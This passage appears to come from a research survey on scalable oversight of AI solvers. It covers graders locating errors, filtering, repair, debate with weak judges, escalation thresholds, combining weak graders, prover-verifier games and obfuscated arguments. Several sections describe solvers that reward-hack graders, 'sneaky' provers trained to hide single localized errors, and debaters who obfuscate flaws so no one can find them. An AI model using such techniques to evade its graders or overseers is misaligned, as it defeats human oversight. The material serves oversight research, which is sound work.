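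A capability gap can't explain these misses, because the newest graders are far more capable than the solver. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) notes that GPT-4o powered the agents in all 184 runs. The graders also knew that every run had failed. One possible cause is that they saw at most 1,500 characters of each step, which may have hidden some evidence. Another is that the labels are debatable, since the annotators were often unsure.

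Later work handles the ambiguity in different ways. *RecordRoute* (2026) uses a scoring rule that can accept more than one step as the decisive error. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) counts an early step that wasted time or money as the cause only if the lost resources plausibly kept the agent from avoiding the later failure. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) tries to avoid using step labels because finding the cause of a failure requires an expert, whereas software can often detect the failure itself. It compares each step with patterns in other failed runs.

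### Features that make errors easier to locate

**Explicit premises.** The deduction problems in *LSR-Ben* and the PL3 proofs both supply all the information needed. Each line in PL3 also names the formulas it rests on, which a grader of an ordinary written solution has to work out. Gemini-3.8-flash located 37% of the errors in the deduction problems, while the related Gemini 3.0 Pro and 3.1 Pro located about 90% in PL3. Planted errors and cleaner labels probably account for part of this difference. Explicit rules help only if the grader knows them. Lojban has a formal grammar, but the models fell well short of the human expert.

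**Steps that can be checked alone.** Arkoudas and Batzoglou also had models write proofs in the PL3 language. GPT-5.2 derived "A15" from "A16 or A15", an elementary mistake. When asked whether that single inference was valid, it rejected the inference and gave a counterexample. The researchers repeated this test with nine leading models, using one logical error from each faulty proof, for a total of 58 to 161 errors per model. Every model recognized all of its own errors. A grader could therefore have the knowledge to reject a step and still overlook it in a long text. This test can't be used for a step whose correctness depends on a web page that has since changed, or on what the agent knew at the time.

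Disagreement among experts limits how well any grader can score, and it seems to grow with the length of the work. The *TRAJDEBUG* annotators labelled the critical error in 400 customer-service runs, averaging 29 steps, and 86 programming runs, averaging 120. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.91 on customer service and 0.67 on programming. However, graders don't always score higher where experts agree more. All three *LSR-Ben* annotators agreed on 82% of the chemistry solutions and 72% of the mixed logic problems, but Gemini-3.8-flash scored 55 on chemistry and 69 on mixed logic.

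## What an overseer can do with a located error

An overseer who receives a grader's report can discard the solution, send it back for repair, show the objection to a judge, or ask a stronger checker. Discarding requires only a verdict. Repair requires a step to restart from, and a judge needs a true objection that is easy to confirm, which can be to any step in the solution.

### Filtering out flawed solutions

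Suppose a solver writes 1,000 solutions, 100 of them flawed, and the overseer keeps only those a grader accepts. The grader accepts 95% of the correct solutions, or 855. Zhou and colleagues measured one grader that caught 68% of flawed solutions from a weak solver and 17% from a strong one. At the higher rate, 32 flawed solutions get through and make up 3.6% of those accepted. At the lower rate, 83 get through and make up 8.8%. Without a grader, 10% would be flawed, so at the lower rate the overseer discards 45 correct solutions and reduces the flawed share by only 1.2 percentage points.

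A stronger solver also makes fewer mistakes, which can offset the lower catch rate. If only 40 of its 1,000 solutions were flawed, a catch rate of 17% would leave 3.5% of the accepted solutions flawed, about the same as for the weak solver, but the grader would have contributed little to that result. In the original example, reducing the flawed share to 1% would mean accepting only eight flawed solutions, which requires a catch rate of about 92%. A better grader may not achieve this, because its advantage shrinks when the solver is strong, as noted earlier. Zhou and colleagues also found that better graders had little advantage on very easy and very hard problems.

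The exact step becomes important when the overseer wants to recover correct solutions that the grader rejected. With a catch rate of 0.68, the grader rejects 113 solutions, 45 of them correct. An overseer could read only the flagged step in each and readmit the solution if that step looks sound. Suppose the location rate is 40%. The overseer then confirms 40 errors and readmits all 45 correct solutions. But the grader flagged the wrong step in the other 28 flawed solutions, and if those steps look sound, the overseer readmits these solutions too. Now 60 of the 960 accepted solutions are flawed, or 6.3%, compared with 3.6% before the review.

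### Restarting from the error

The idea that knowing where an error is helps with fixing it goes back to *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the BIG-Bench Mistake dataset and tested finding and fixing errors separately. Google's PaLM 2 Unicorn wrote solutions to five kinds of simple puzzle, and annotators or a program marked the first error in each. The researchers cut the solution off just before the error and had the same model write that step again, with some randomness, until it produced something different or reached eight tries. The model then finished the solution from there.

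For comparison, they restarted other runs from a random location. The table shows the percentage of wrong final answers that became right and the percentage of right ones that became wrong. Some solutions contained an error but still reached the right answer, so the method could also make a right answer wrong.

| Task | Average steps | Wrong answers fixed: true location | Wrong answers fixed: random location | Right answers lost: true location | Right answers lost: random location |
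|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 11.7 | 23.5 | 11.8 | 11.1 | 15.6 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 5.4 | 43.9 | 20.4 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Logical deduction | 8.3 | 36.9 | 21.6 | 11.4 | 13.3 |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 5.0 | 18.0 | 10.6 | 0.0 | 8.9 |
| Matching brackets | 24.5 | 18.1 | 5.2 | 6.8 | 15.9 |

Giving the model the true error location worked clearly better than giving it a random one, especially on the longest solutions. But even with the true location, the model fixed fewer than half of its wrong answers on every task, so the claim that models can correct errors once they know the location is only sometimes true when they get one attempt.

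Whether the method helps overall depends on how often the solver was already right. On the object-tracking task, Tyen and colleagues calculate that a solver with 50% accuracy would rise to 68.6%, while one with 99% accuracy would fall to 92.8%. These figures put the break-even point at about 87%, though this is a rough estimate because the 6.7% loss among initially correct solutions is only three out of 45. Still, they suggest that repair is riskiest for the strongest solvers, which have few wrong answers to fix and many right ones to lose.

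The researchers also simulated graders of different accuracy. For most tasks, the gains exceeded the losses once the grader gave the correct location, or correctly reported no error, about 60% to 70% of the time. None of the five models they tested in 2023 reached that level. GPT-4 did best, with 52.9% on its best prompt. A small classifier, trained on four of the tasks and tested on the fifth, scored between 6% and 38%.

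Graders have improved a lot since then, though unevenly. GPT-5 located 68% of the first errors in the much harder *Hard2Verify* proofs, and the best models located about 90% in formal logic. But in 2025, *LLMs cannot spot math errors* reported that models struggled to locate mistakes in mathematics solutions even when given a reference solution. The 60% to 70% threshold also comes from PaLM 2 on these puzzles, so a grader that passes it on other material may not be good enough for repair.

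Current solvers also use feedback differently. The method used with PaLM 2 made it try again without telling it what was wrong with the step. When Nemotron-3-super retried competition problems in the *Reasoning Jury* study, it scored five points higher with an explanation of each error than with the step numbers alone. A solver that can read criticism may benefit more from a correct objection than from the exact location of the error.

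In a plain restart, naming a step too early does less harm than naming one too late. If the grader names a step before the first error, the solver redoes some sound work but gets another chance at the faulty step. If it names a later step, the error stays in the text and the solver builds on it again. The named step therefore needs to be at or before the first error, and preferably not far before it.

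### Building a solution one checked step at a time

A checker can also check each step as the solver writes it. Suppose a solver has a 50% chance of writing a sound next step when all its previous steps are sound. Its chance of writing 20 sound steps in a row is 0.5²⁰, about one in a million. If a perfect checker makes it retry each bad step, it needs an average of two tries per step, or about 40 in total. If the system allows 16 tries per step, the chance that all 16 fail at some step in the solution is about 0.03%.

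Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026), in *Verify to Amplify*, prove that something similar holds for a checker that has to learn the task and makes mistakes on the way. Their theorem has four main assumptions:

- On a share γ of the problems, the solver has at least probability α of writing a correct next step after any correct beginning. Several solvers can share the work, as long as one of them meets this condition at each step.
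- The learning method searches a set of possible checkers that includes one that always agrees with an expert.
- The expert labels steps during training, and later problems come from the same distribution as the training problems.
- On any sequence of examples consistent with the expert, the learning method accepts at most Mₛ bad steps and rejects at most M_c good ones.

The overseer chooses an error level ε and a failure probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, training produces a system that either gives a full solution or answers "I don't know", with these limits on a new problem:

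P(wrong solution) ≤ ε × Mₛ / (Mₛ + M_c)

P("I don't know") ≤ (1 − γ) + ε + δ

For example, with Mₛ = 1, M_c = 99, ε = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.01, the system gives a wrong solution at most 0.1% of the time and declines to answer at most 21% of the time. These limits don't include α, but α determines how many tries the system must allow per step. The guarantee requires a lot of expert labelling. In this example, the first stage of training alone would use about 8,000 problems, and the expert would label many steps in each.

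The first limit depends on the bad steps a checker accepts, because nothing later removes them. Rejecting a good step usually only requires another try. The same asymmetry appears in repair, and here it affects how the checker should learn. Balcan and colleagues give the example of n possible checkers, each of which rejects exactly one step and accepts everything else. With n = 1,000, a learner that must never accept a bad step may wrongly reject 999 good ones before it finds the right checker. A learner that may accept one bad step can accept everything until it makes that mistake, which identifies the right checker.

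They also prove that a checker can't always learn well from records of an expert checking the solver's work. An expert never rejects a good step, so the records don't show what the solver does after a wrongful rejection. If the solver responds to one by proposing a subtle error, the checker won't have seen that error in training. In the case they construct, training on the checker's own interactions with the solver avoids this problem.

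This use needs the exact first error, or equivalently a reliable verdict on each new step. The researchers prove the two tasks are about equally hard to learn, under a mild condition. A step must also be more than true to count as correct, because a solver could otherwise write valid steps forever without getting closer to an answer. The theorem applies to tasks where the expert also checks for progress.

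The theorem is of limited use to an overseer who has a strong solver but only a weak grader, because it relies on a good checker to make a weak solver reliable. For research-level work, it is also a strong assumption that a perfect checker is among the candidates, or that an expert can label the steps. If each training problem has only a few correct solutions and all of them are known, these solutions can replace the expert, but such problems are probably easier.

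### A weak critic that suggests a direction

*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) requires much less of the weaker model. The strong model answers a question, the weak model comments on the answer, and the strong model revises it. The comment can be as simple as a note that a condition is missing or that a special case needs checking. The weak model doesn't have to name a step or judge whether the answer is right.

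The table shows the percentage of problems solved in a single attempt and the percentage solved in at least one of 16 attempts. GPQA Diamond (science) and AIME (mathematics) test reasoning, while IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions.

| Test | Strong model | Weak critic | One attempt: alone → with critic | 16 attempts: alone → with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Phi-4, 14B | Phi-4-mini, 3.8B | 50.5 → 52.0 | 83.8 → 90.4 |
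| IFEval | Phi-4, 14B | Phi-4-mini, 3.8B | 61.6 → 72.1 | 77.8 → 90.8 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-1.7B | 71.7 → 75.0 | 86.7 → 90.0 |

On AIME, the critic solved only 40% of the problems alone, a capability gap of 32 points. But the single-attempt gains are only about three more questions on GPQA Diamond and two more problems out of 60 on AIME. The gains with 16 attempts are larger on GPQA Diamond, but an overseer would have to recognize the right answer among the 16 to benefit from them.

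With a critic, the strong model writes two answers per attempt, so it is fairer to compare eight attempts with a critic to 16 without one. On this basis the critic still helps on GPQA Diamond (86.4 with the critic, 83.8 without) and IFEval (88.1 and 77.8), but not on AIME (85.0 and 86.7).

Much of the IFEval gain may come from the chance to revise rather than from the critic's comments. Jin and colleagues did not test revision without a comment, which would have settled this. They did test harmful comments, those that had turned a right answer into a wrong one, where such comments existed. With these, the strong model still reached 88.0 on IFEval in 16 attempts, ten points more than it scored alone. On GPQA Diamond, harmful comments erased the whole benefit (83.3), so the content did matter there.

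In another test, they reused one helpful comment per problem for all 16 answers to that problem, including answers it wasn't about. Performance on GPQA Diamond rose to 92.4, slightly higher than when each answer had its own comment. A comment written for one answer can name the faulty step in another only by luck, so useful advice can evidently be about the problem in general. But the researchers needed the answer key to know which comments were helpful, so an overseer couldn't make the same selection.

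Jin and colleagues then trained strong models on the comments. For each answer, the model that sees the comment serves as the teacher, and the same model without the comment learns to make similar predictions. The average score on IFEval rose from 61.6 to 68.7. On 121 held-out science questions, a 4-billion-parameter model with a 1.7-billion-parameter critic went from 38.2 to 42.7 after six rounds of training, then fell to 39.3 by the tenth. Because 42.7 is the best of ten measurements on the same questions, some of the improvement is probably luck.

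The larger problem for oversight is that choosing the training comments required knowing the right answers. The researchers kept a comment only if the revised answer was correct and the comment passed a second check for relevance. An overseer who knows the right answers could also reward them directly, so the result doesn't yet show that weak comments can train a strong model on problems nobody can grade.

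### One critique for a weak judge

In the previous method, the weak model advises the strong model, which makes the decision. In debate, strong models argue and a weaker judge gives the verdict. The judge only has to check the error that the critic claims to have found, rather than find one unaided.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this on 976 programming problems and the 120 visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, which require inferring a rule from examples and applying it to a new grid. A strong model proposes an answer and argues for it. A second copy of that model, the critic, says whether it agrees and why. The critic doesn't have to object; if it did, it would produce false objections to correct answers. In the baseline, called consultancy, the judge sees only the proposer's answer and argument.

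The score is the average of two ordinary F1 scores, one for identifying correct answers and one for identifying wrong ones. It differs from the F1 used for error location. The last column shows debate's score minus consultancy's, in points.

| Strong model | Judge | Task | Strong model solves (%) | Judge solves (%) | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | code | 73.7 | 65.2 | +14.0 |
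| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | code | 65.2 | 52.0 | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | code | 67.7 | 59.0 | +1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | 62.5 | 12.5 | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | puzzles | 60.5 | 28.8 | +15.7 |

The capability gap doesn't predict these gains. The first and third pairs have almost the same gap, about nine points, but debate helped only the first. The gains also depend on prompt wording. A simpler prompt cut the first pair's gain to 7.3 points, mostly by improving the baseline.

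Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions that held for the three judge-critic pairs that gained and failed for the two that didn't. The critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must test the critic's claim before relying on it. The gpt-oss-20B judge worked through the answer itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. It summarized what the critic said instead. The judges in the three successful pairs kept checking in at least 91% of cases. Both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so these results can't show which one matters more.

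Where debate worked, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers, without rejecting noticeably more of the right ones. A critic might give an input on which a program fails, or point out a grid that contradicts the proposed rule. Such an objection helps the judge reject a wrong answer if it is true and the judge can check it, even if it doesn't identify where the solver's reasoning first went wrong.

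Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. For the successful pairs, verdicts based on the opening statements alone matched verdicts from the full debate, with rebuttals, in 94% to 99% of cases. The shorter procedure of answer, critique and judgment therefore seems to be enough when the goal is a verdict.

A critic's reply alone may not be enough for a very weak judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trains a model on a judge's verdicts and varies the number of turns. When the judge could not reason before answering and had to respond in under fifty words, its verdicts tracked the truth better during training if a critic replied to the first speaker, and better still if the first speaker then answered the critic. With a normal judge, the first speaker's answer made no difference. These results are compatible with those of the previous study, which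 measured verdicts on fixed models rather than what happens as a model learns from them.

An overseer can check both of Elasky and colleagues' conditions in advance by comparing the critic and the judge on problems with known answers. The overseer can't tell from this check how they behave on problems that no one can mark. The critic is also a copy of the solver, so it will tend to overlook the same errors, and most of its mistakes were approvals of wrong answers.

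### When to pay for a stronger check

An overseer with a weak grader and some access to a reliable but expensive checker, such as a human expert, has to decide which solutions to send to the checker. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule with two thresholds. The weak grader gives each solution a score between 0 and 1. The system accepts the solution if the score is above the upper threshold, rejects it if the score is below the lower one, and sends it to the checker if the score is in between.

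The system adjusts its thresholds as results come in. The overseer sets two targets: α, the share of flawed solutions that the system may accept without a strong check, and β, the share of correct solutions that it may reject without one. The system also sends a random sample of the clear cases to the strong checker. Without these audits, it could keep accepting flawed solutions with high scores, and the errors would go undetected.

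Whenever the strong checker finds a flawed solution, the upper threshold τ changes by

η × (1 − α) / q if w was above τ, or −η × α / q if it was not,

where η is a small step size and q is the probability that a solution in that region gets a strong check. Take η = 0.01, α = 0.1 and audits of one clear case in ten. If an audit finds a flawed solution that the system would have accepted, τ rises by 0.01 × 0.9 / 0.1 = 0.09. If the flawed solution was in the middle region, where every solution gets a strong check, τ falls by only 0.001. One miss therefore makes the system much more cautious, and many successes slowly relax it. Dividing by q makes each audited case count for the ones that nobody audited. The lower threshold follows the corresponding rule for correct solutions.

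Kiyani and colleagues prove that this procedure keeps both error rates near their targets whatever the solver, the problems or the quality of the weak grader. After N flawed solutions, with probability at least 1 − δ, the share accepted without a strong check is at most α plus

(1 + 2η/q) / (ηN) + √(2 ln(4/δ) / (Nq)) + ln(4/δ) / (3Nq),

where q is now the lowest audit probability. The same limit applies to wrongly rejected solutions, with β in place of α.

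With δ = 0.05 and the settings above, the extra term is about 11 percentage points after 10,000 flawed solutions and 43 points after 1,000. For the 100 flawed solutions in the filtering example, it exceeds 100 points whatever the step size, so the guarantee places no limit on the error rate. Performance can be much better than this worst case. In the researchers' experiments, both error rates settled near their 15% targets.

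The amount of work this method saves the strong checker depends on the weak grader, although the guarantee doesn't. Suppose the grader's scores are unrelated to correctness and both targets are 15%. The thresholds would then accept the top-scoring 15% of solutions and reject the bottom 15%, leaving 70% for the strong checker before any audits. A grader with an acceptance rate of 95% and a catch rate of 17% isn't much better, since it gives most flawed solutions the same verdict as correct ones. As solvers outgrow the grader, the strong checker's workload approaches that of checking everything, but errors don't increase unnoticed.

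In tests on small Sudoku puzzles, using a strong check on every proposed digit solved 44.2% of puzzles with 5.32 strong checks per puzzle, while using the weak score alone solved 33.6%. The two-threshold rule, with targets of 1%, solved 43.1% with 2.87 strong checks per puzzle. On the hardest MATH problems, where the weak scores were less decisive, the rule reached 60% with two strong checks per problem, compared with 63.5% and 2.8 checks for the strong checker alone.

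The targets are also averages over all solutions. A system could meet a target of 10% while accepting every solution with a missing case, if such solutions make up less than a tenth of the flawed ones. Kiyani and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest thresholds that depend on the problem. The method also assumes that the strong checker is right, so it can't be used on work that no available checker can judge.

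The rule uses only a score. A location could shorten each strong check, because the expert could start with the suspicious step, and a rough region would be enough for that. But the audits cover solutions that the grader scored highly, where it has flagged no step, so the expert has to read them from beginning to end.

### Combining many weak graders

Some overseers will have no expert but many mediocre graders, which a method called *Weaver* combines. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.3-70B write 100 answers to each question, then used 33 reward models and prompted judges to choose the best one. "Weak" here means unreliable rather than small, as the graders had between 7 and 72 billion parameters and some were as large as the solver.

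A simple vote treats all graders alike, but a good grader deserves more weight. Suppose half of the answers are correct. A good grader, with an acceptance rate of 90% and a catch rate of 70%, accepts an answer, and two poor ones, with rates of 60% and 50%, reject it. If their mistakes are independent, the odds that the answer is correct are

(0.9 / 0.3) × (0.4 / 0.5) × (0.4 / 0.5) = 1.92,

or a probability of 66%. A majority vote would have rejected it.

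The difficulty is estimating those rates without labels. *Weaver* infers them from how often graders agree. If a share p of the answers is correct, and graders 1 and 2 make independent mistakes, the chance that both accept an answer is

p × A₁ × A₂ + (1 − p) × (1 − C₁) × (1 − C₂),

where A is the acceptance rate and C the catch rate. Two copies of the good grader above would each accept 60% of answers and would both accept 45%. Two graders that accepted 60% at random would both accept only 36%. The extra agreement is evidence that both respond to something real, and with many pairs of graders, the method can find the rates that fit best. It uses labels for about 1% of the data, mainly to estimate p and to turn scores into yes-or-no votes.

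On four tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge, the solver's first answer was right 68.4% of the time on average. Taking its most common answer gave 72.2%, and *Weaver* gave 87.7%. A perfect grader would have reached only 91.9%, because for some questions none of the solver's 100 answers was right. With an 8-billion-parameter solver and graders no larger, taking the most common answer gave 57.2% and *Weaver* gave 70.0%. A grader with only 400 million parameters, trained to imitate *Weaver*'s scores, kept about 98% of *Weaver*'s performance when it judged the 70-billion-parameter solver's answers by itself. But it had learned from the combined verdicts of the large graders, so this result is only weak evidence of what small graders could do without such help.

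The method's weak point is its assumption that graders make independent mistakes. If two graders tend to accept the same wrong answers, their agreement makes both look more accurate than they are. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found diminishing returns from adding graders, which they attribute partly to shared biases on hard questions. The similarity between strong models' mistakes, described earlier, would make this problem worse. One refinement of the method also groups questions by the observed share of right answers, which an overseer without labels couldn't calculate.

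Even so, agreement among graders can help an overseer decide which cases to escalate. *Weaver*, a summary by Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and Chen of their own project, reports results for GPQA Diamond. Individual graders were right 43% to 62% of the time. When more than 20 of them agreed, their joint decision was right 91% of the time, and when they split evenly, it was right 48% of the time. An overseer could send the split cases to an expert and audit a few of the others. The graders score whole answers, so this approach doesn't require locating the wrong step, but it also doesn't show the expert where to look.

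## Solvers trained against the grader or trained to be checkable

In nearly all the benchmarks described so far, the solvers had no incentive to hide their mistakes. Even the persuasive flawed solutions in *FindTheFlaws* came from prompting and expert editing, and Recchia and colleagues note that none came from training a model against a grader. An overseer who rewards the solver based on a grader's verdicts will face a different mix of errors.

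### When the grader's verdict is the reward

Suppose that 80% of a solver's flawed solutions contain errors that the grader catches 90% of the time, and the other 20% contain errors that it catches 10% of the time. The grader's overall catch rate is 74%. Training on the grader's verdicts makes the solver write more of whatever the grader accepted. If the flawed solutions in each round have the same mix of errors as those the grader accepted in the previous round, the catch rate falls to 35% after one round and 14% after two, so the location rate is then at most 14%. This can happen even if the grader doesn't change and the solver has no intention of deceiving it.

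The solver can become more accurate at the same time. If half of its solutions were correct at the start and the grader accepts 95% of correct solutions, the same two rounds raise its accuracy to 84%. The overseer would see a better solver and might not notice that the grader now misses six out of seven of the remaining errors. In this example, accuracy would eventually fall only if the grader accepted some kind of flawed solution at a higher rate than correct ones, because training would then replace correct solutions with that kind.

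Choosing the best of many solutions has a similar effect without any training. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, analyze a system that generates N solutions and keeps the one the grader scores highest. If scores and true quality are normally distributed with correlation ρ, the expected quality of the chosen solution, in standard deviations above the average, is

ρ × (the expected maximum of N standard normal draws).

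A grader with ρ = 0.5 therefore gives half the benefit of a perfect one. With 16 candidates, a perfect grader gives a gain of about 1.8 standard deviations, and the weaker grader would need nearly 3,000 candidates to match it.

In practice, adding candidates can hurt, although it always helps in this model. A grader's mistakes follow patterns, and a large enough pool will contain solutions that fit them. The researchers tested this on short programs, where running a program shows how good it is. Choosing programs by running them raised the true score steadily from 0.08 with one candidate to 0.83 with 2,048. Choosing with a simple learned grader helped up to about 512 candidates, after which the true score dropped to 0.10. In a larger version of the test, the benefit leveled off instead of reversing.

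Reddy M and Karmakar also tested language models as judges of programs. A weak judge became less reliable as the number of candidates grew, while a stronger judge's reliability fell significantly less. Prompting a model to persuade the judge did not raise the judge's scores, but selecting among honest solutions turned up some that the judge greatly overrated.

The effect was larger when they trained a solver by reinforcement learning against a fixed learned grader. The grader's scores kept rising while the true reward, measured by running the programs, fell by 90%. When the researchers kept retraining the grader with true results for 10% of the programs, the solver's true reward stayed six times as high as with the fixed grader. Many of these experiments are deliberately small, so the exact figures may not carry over to frontier models. They suggest, though, that a grader used as a reward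 needs continual retraining on the solver's latest errors, labelled by something more reliable than the grader.

### Prover-verifier games

One way to get those errors is to train a second solver, or the same solver in a second role, to produce them. Anil, Zhang and colleagues proposed this kind of training in 2021 as the prover-verifier game, in which a powerful but untrusted prover writes a justification and a weaker but trusted verifier checks it. The game aims for completeness, meaning that a suitable prover can always convince the verifier of a correct answer, and soundness, meaning that no prover can convince it of an incorrect one. Perfect soundness is a catch rate of 100% against every possible solver, including those trained to get flawed work accepted.

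Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, applied the idea at OpenAI to models of the GPT-4 family and grade-school mathematics. A single solver plays two roles, and the prompt tells it which. In the helpful role it earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the grader, and in the sneaky role for incorrect solutions that convince it. Each round has three stages:

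1. The researchers train a new grader to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. The examples come from the starting solver and the solvers of all earlier rounds.
2. They train the solver by reinforcement learning against this grader, in both roles, beginning again from its original state.
3. They add its new solutions to the examples for the next grader, labelled by whether the final answer is right.

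The reward depends on how a solution's score compares with the average for that problem and role. In the helpful role, a correct solution that scores 2 points above average earns 2, and an incorrect one with the same score loses 2. In the sneaky role, the incorrect solution earns 2 and the correct one loses 2. Any solution that scores below average gets −1 in either role, even a correct one in the helpful role. A different reward, which put correctness first, worked less well. The researchers suspect that under that reward the two roles developed different styles, which let the grader tell them apart without learning to check the mathematics.

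For comparison, the researchers trained another solver only to get the right final answer. It became the most accurate, but it began solving each question in several ways, and its text later became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds per solution judged its work less accurately and more slowly than the untrained solver's. After the prover-verifier game, the helpful solver's solutions were as easy to judge as at the start. It had become much more accurate, but was still less accurate than the solver trained only on answers. This gap in accuracy is known as the legibility tax.

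The graders also became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues trained separate sneaky solvers against the grader from each round and counted how many training steps they needed to fool it. After the first round, none could fool a grader with a hundredth of the solver's training compute within 8,000 steps. A grader with a thousandth of the compute could still be fooled until the fifth round.

The size of the gap between solver and grader mattered. Training followed the same pattern for graders with between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the solver's compute. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak solvers whose work was hard to read. With a grader as large as the solver, the solver became accurate but its work was hard to read, and the grader did not become more robust. The researchers suggest that a very small grader may be unable to check the work at all,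 while a solver can more easily predict the mistakes of a grader similar to itself. They could not rule out badly chosen training settings as the cause. If their explanation is right, a moderate gap can help this kind of training, which fits the earlier finding that graders miss more errors by solvers that resemble them.

The sneaky role seems essential for making solutions readable. Kirchner and colleagues also trained a solver that had no assigned role and earned the grader's score for any solution, right or wrong. In each round, they trained it until fewer than 20% of its answers were right. Retraining the grader on these failures generally delayed the next collapse in accuracy, but people became no better at judging the solutions. This last result is tentative because the human test was a pilot study with design flaws.

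### What the game does to the location of errors

The sneaky solver's flaws became more localized over the training rounds. When GPT-4 rated small portions of each flawed solution, the average rating rose while the lowest stayed very low. Late in training, a typical flawed solution therefore had one bad passage in otherwise sound text. This makes it easier to agree on where the first error is, but probably makes the error harder to find, because a grader has fewer other mistakes to notice.

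The study can't show which effect is stronger, because the grader scored each solution as a whole and the human judges gave only a verdict. Recchia and colleagues point out that most research on scalable oversight has this limitation. A judge may reject a flawed solution without finding the real flaw, in which case there is less reason to expect the method to work on new problems. Training with the game also requires problems with known answers, and all of these results come from one fairly easy problem set.

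Kirchner and colleagues suggested avoiding the legibility tax by letting one model solve the problem and another write up the solution. Kim and Lee (2026) turned this into a training method in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They first train the solver only for correctness, then train a translator to rewrite its solutions so that a weaker grader can check them, without changing the answer. In their version of the game, translators are both faithful and checkable at equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its strategy.

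This separation can hide the solver's original error. The translator has to keep the solver's answer even when it is wrong, so the rewritten solution must then contain an error, but not necessarily the one the solver made. Suppose a solver forgot a case and the translator reached the same wrong answer through a false inequality. A grader that named the inequality would have located the first error in the text it read, which would be enough to reject the answer but would not help the solver repair its own reasoning. The rewriting method of Zhu and colleagues, described earlier, also keeps the answer and could have the same problem.

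### Errors that nobody can find

Training for checkability depends on someone being able to find a flaw if they look hard enough. But in 2020, Barnes and Christiano described the obfuscated arguments problem, in which both sides of a debate can know that an argument contains a flaw and neither can say where it is. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with prime numbers.

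Some fast tests can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors. If n is an odd prime, dividing 2ⁿ⁻¹ by n leaves a remainder of 1. For n = 15, 2¹⁴ = 16,384 leaves a remainder of 4, so 15 can't be prime, but the calculation doesn't give its factors, 3 and 5. More reliable tests of this kind work even for numbers with hundreds of digits, but nobody knows a fast way for ordinary computers to find the factors of such numbers.

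Now suppose a debater claims that a huge number x is prime, when it is really the product of two large primes. The debater divides the possible factors up to the square root of x into 1,000 ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Exactly one of these claims is false. The opponent knows from the fast test that x is not prime, but would have to factor x to find the false claim. If the opponent picks a range to examine, the debater can divide it into smaller ranges and make the same claim about each.

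A grader that reads this argument could have a catch rate of 100% and a location rate of about 0.1%, no better than picking a range at random. Making the grader as capable as the solver wouldn't help, because the solver can't locate the error either. In most of the failures in earlier sections, by contrast, experts had found and labelled the errors. A benchmark with expert labels can't include an error the experts couldn't locate, so these benchmarks don't show how common such arguments are. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that obfuscation arose naturally in Barnes's earlier experiments, which suggests that it is more than a theoretical possibility.

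Whether the error can be located also depends on how an error is defined. Under the *ProcessBench* rule, a strict grader could flag the first range for missing justification, because the debater asserted without proof that it contains no factor. Under the narrower rule of Yeadon and colleagues, only the false claim counts, and nobody can find it. However, the strict grader would also reject the same list of claims if x really were prime and every claim were true. An earlier debate method from 2024 accepts such rejections by requiring debaters to write out the complete argument in a form that people can judge. It gives up the main advantage of debate, that the judge has to examine only a small part of the argument.

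### Betting on where the error might be

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a debate in which the honest side doesn't have to find the error. One model, the prover, answers a question and splits its argument into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives a probability that each subclaim is true. The prover then picks one subclaim, says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits that subclaim further. This continues until the claims are small enough for a person to judge.

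If the prover is right about the direction of the estimator's error, it earns a reward proportional to the size of the error. In every round before the last, the protocol measures the error by comparing each probability with the ones the estimator gives one level down. In the last round, it uses human judgment.

In the prime number example, suppose the prover divides the possible factors into ten ranges. The estimator can't identify which one contains a factor, so it assigns each a 10% chance. Any range the prover picks most likely contains no factor, in which case the estimate was off by only ten percentage points. If the prover divides that range into ten again, the estimator assigns each part a 1% chance and is most likely off by at most one point. The prover gains little because it can't locate the factor either. It also loses an initial reward for agreeing with the estimator about the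 whole question, since the estimator has run the fast test and assigns a very low probability to x being prime.

The researchers prove that for any prover, even one that obfuscates, there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average reward close to what its correct answers should earn. The estimator needs computing power comparable to the prover's, but the bound on the extra work grows with 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims at each level. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so the guarantee is practical only when each claim is split into a few subclaims.

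To be sure of winning, an honest prover must be able to answer every subclaim correctly, and its argument must be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε probability of being misjudged, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε probability of changing. In the paper's example, two-thirds of studies support a drug. A quarter of those favorable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4 regardless of the number of studies.

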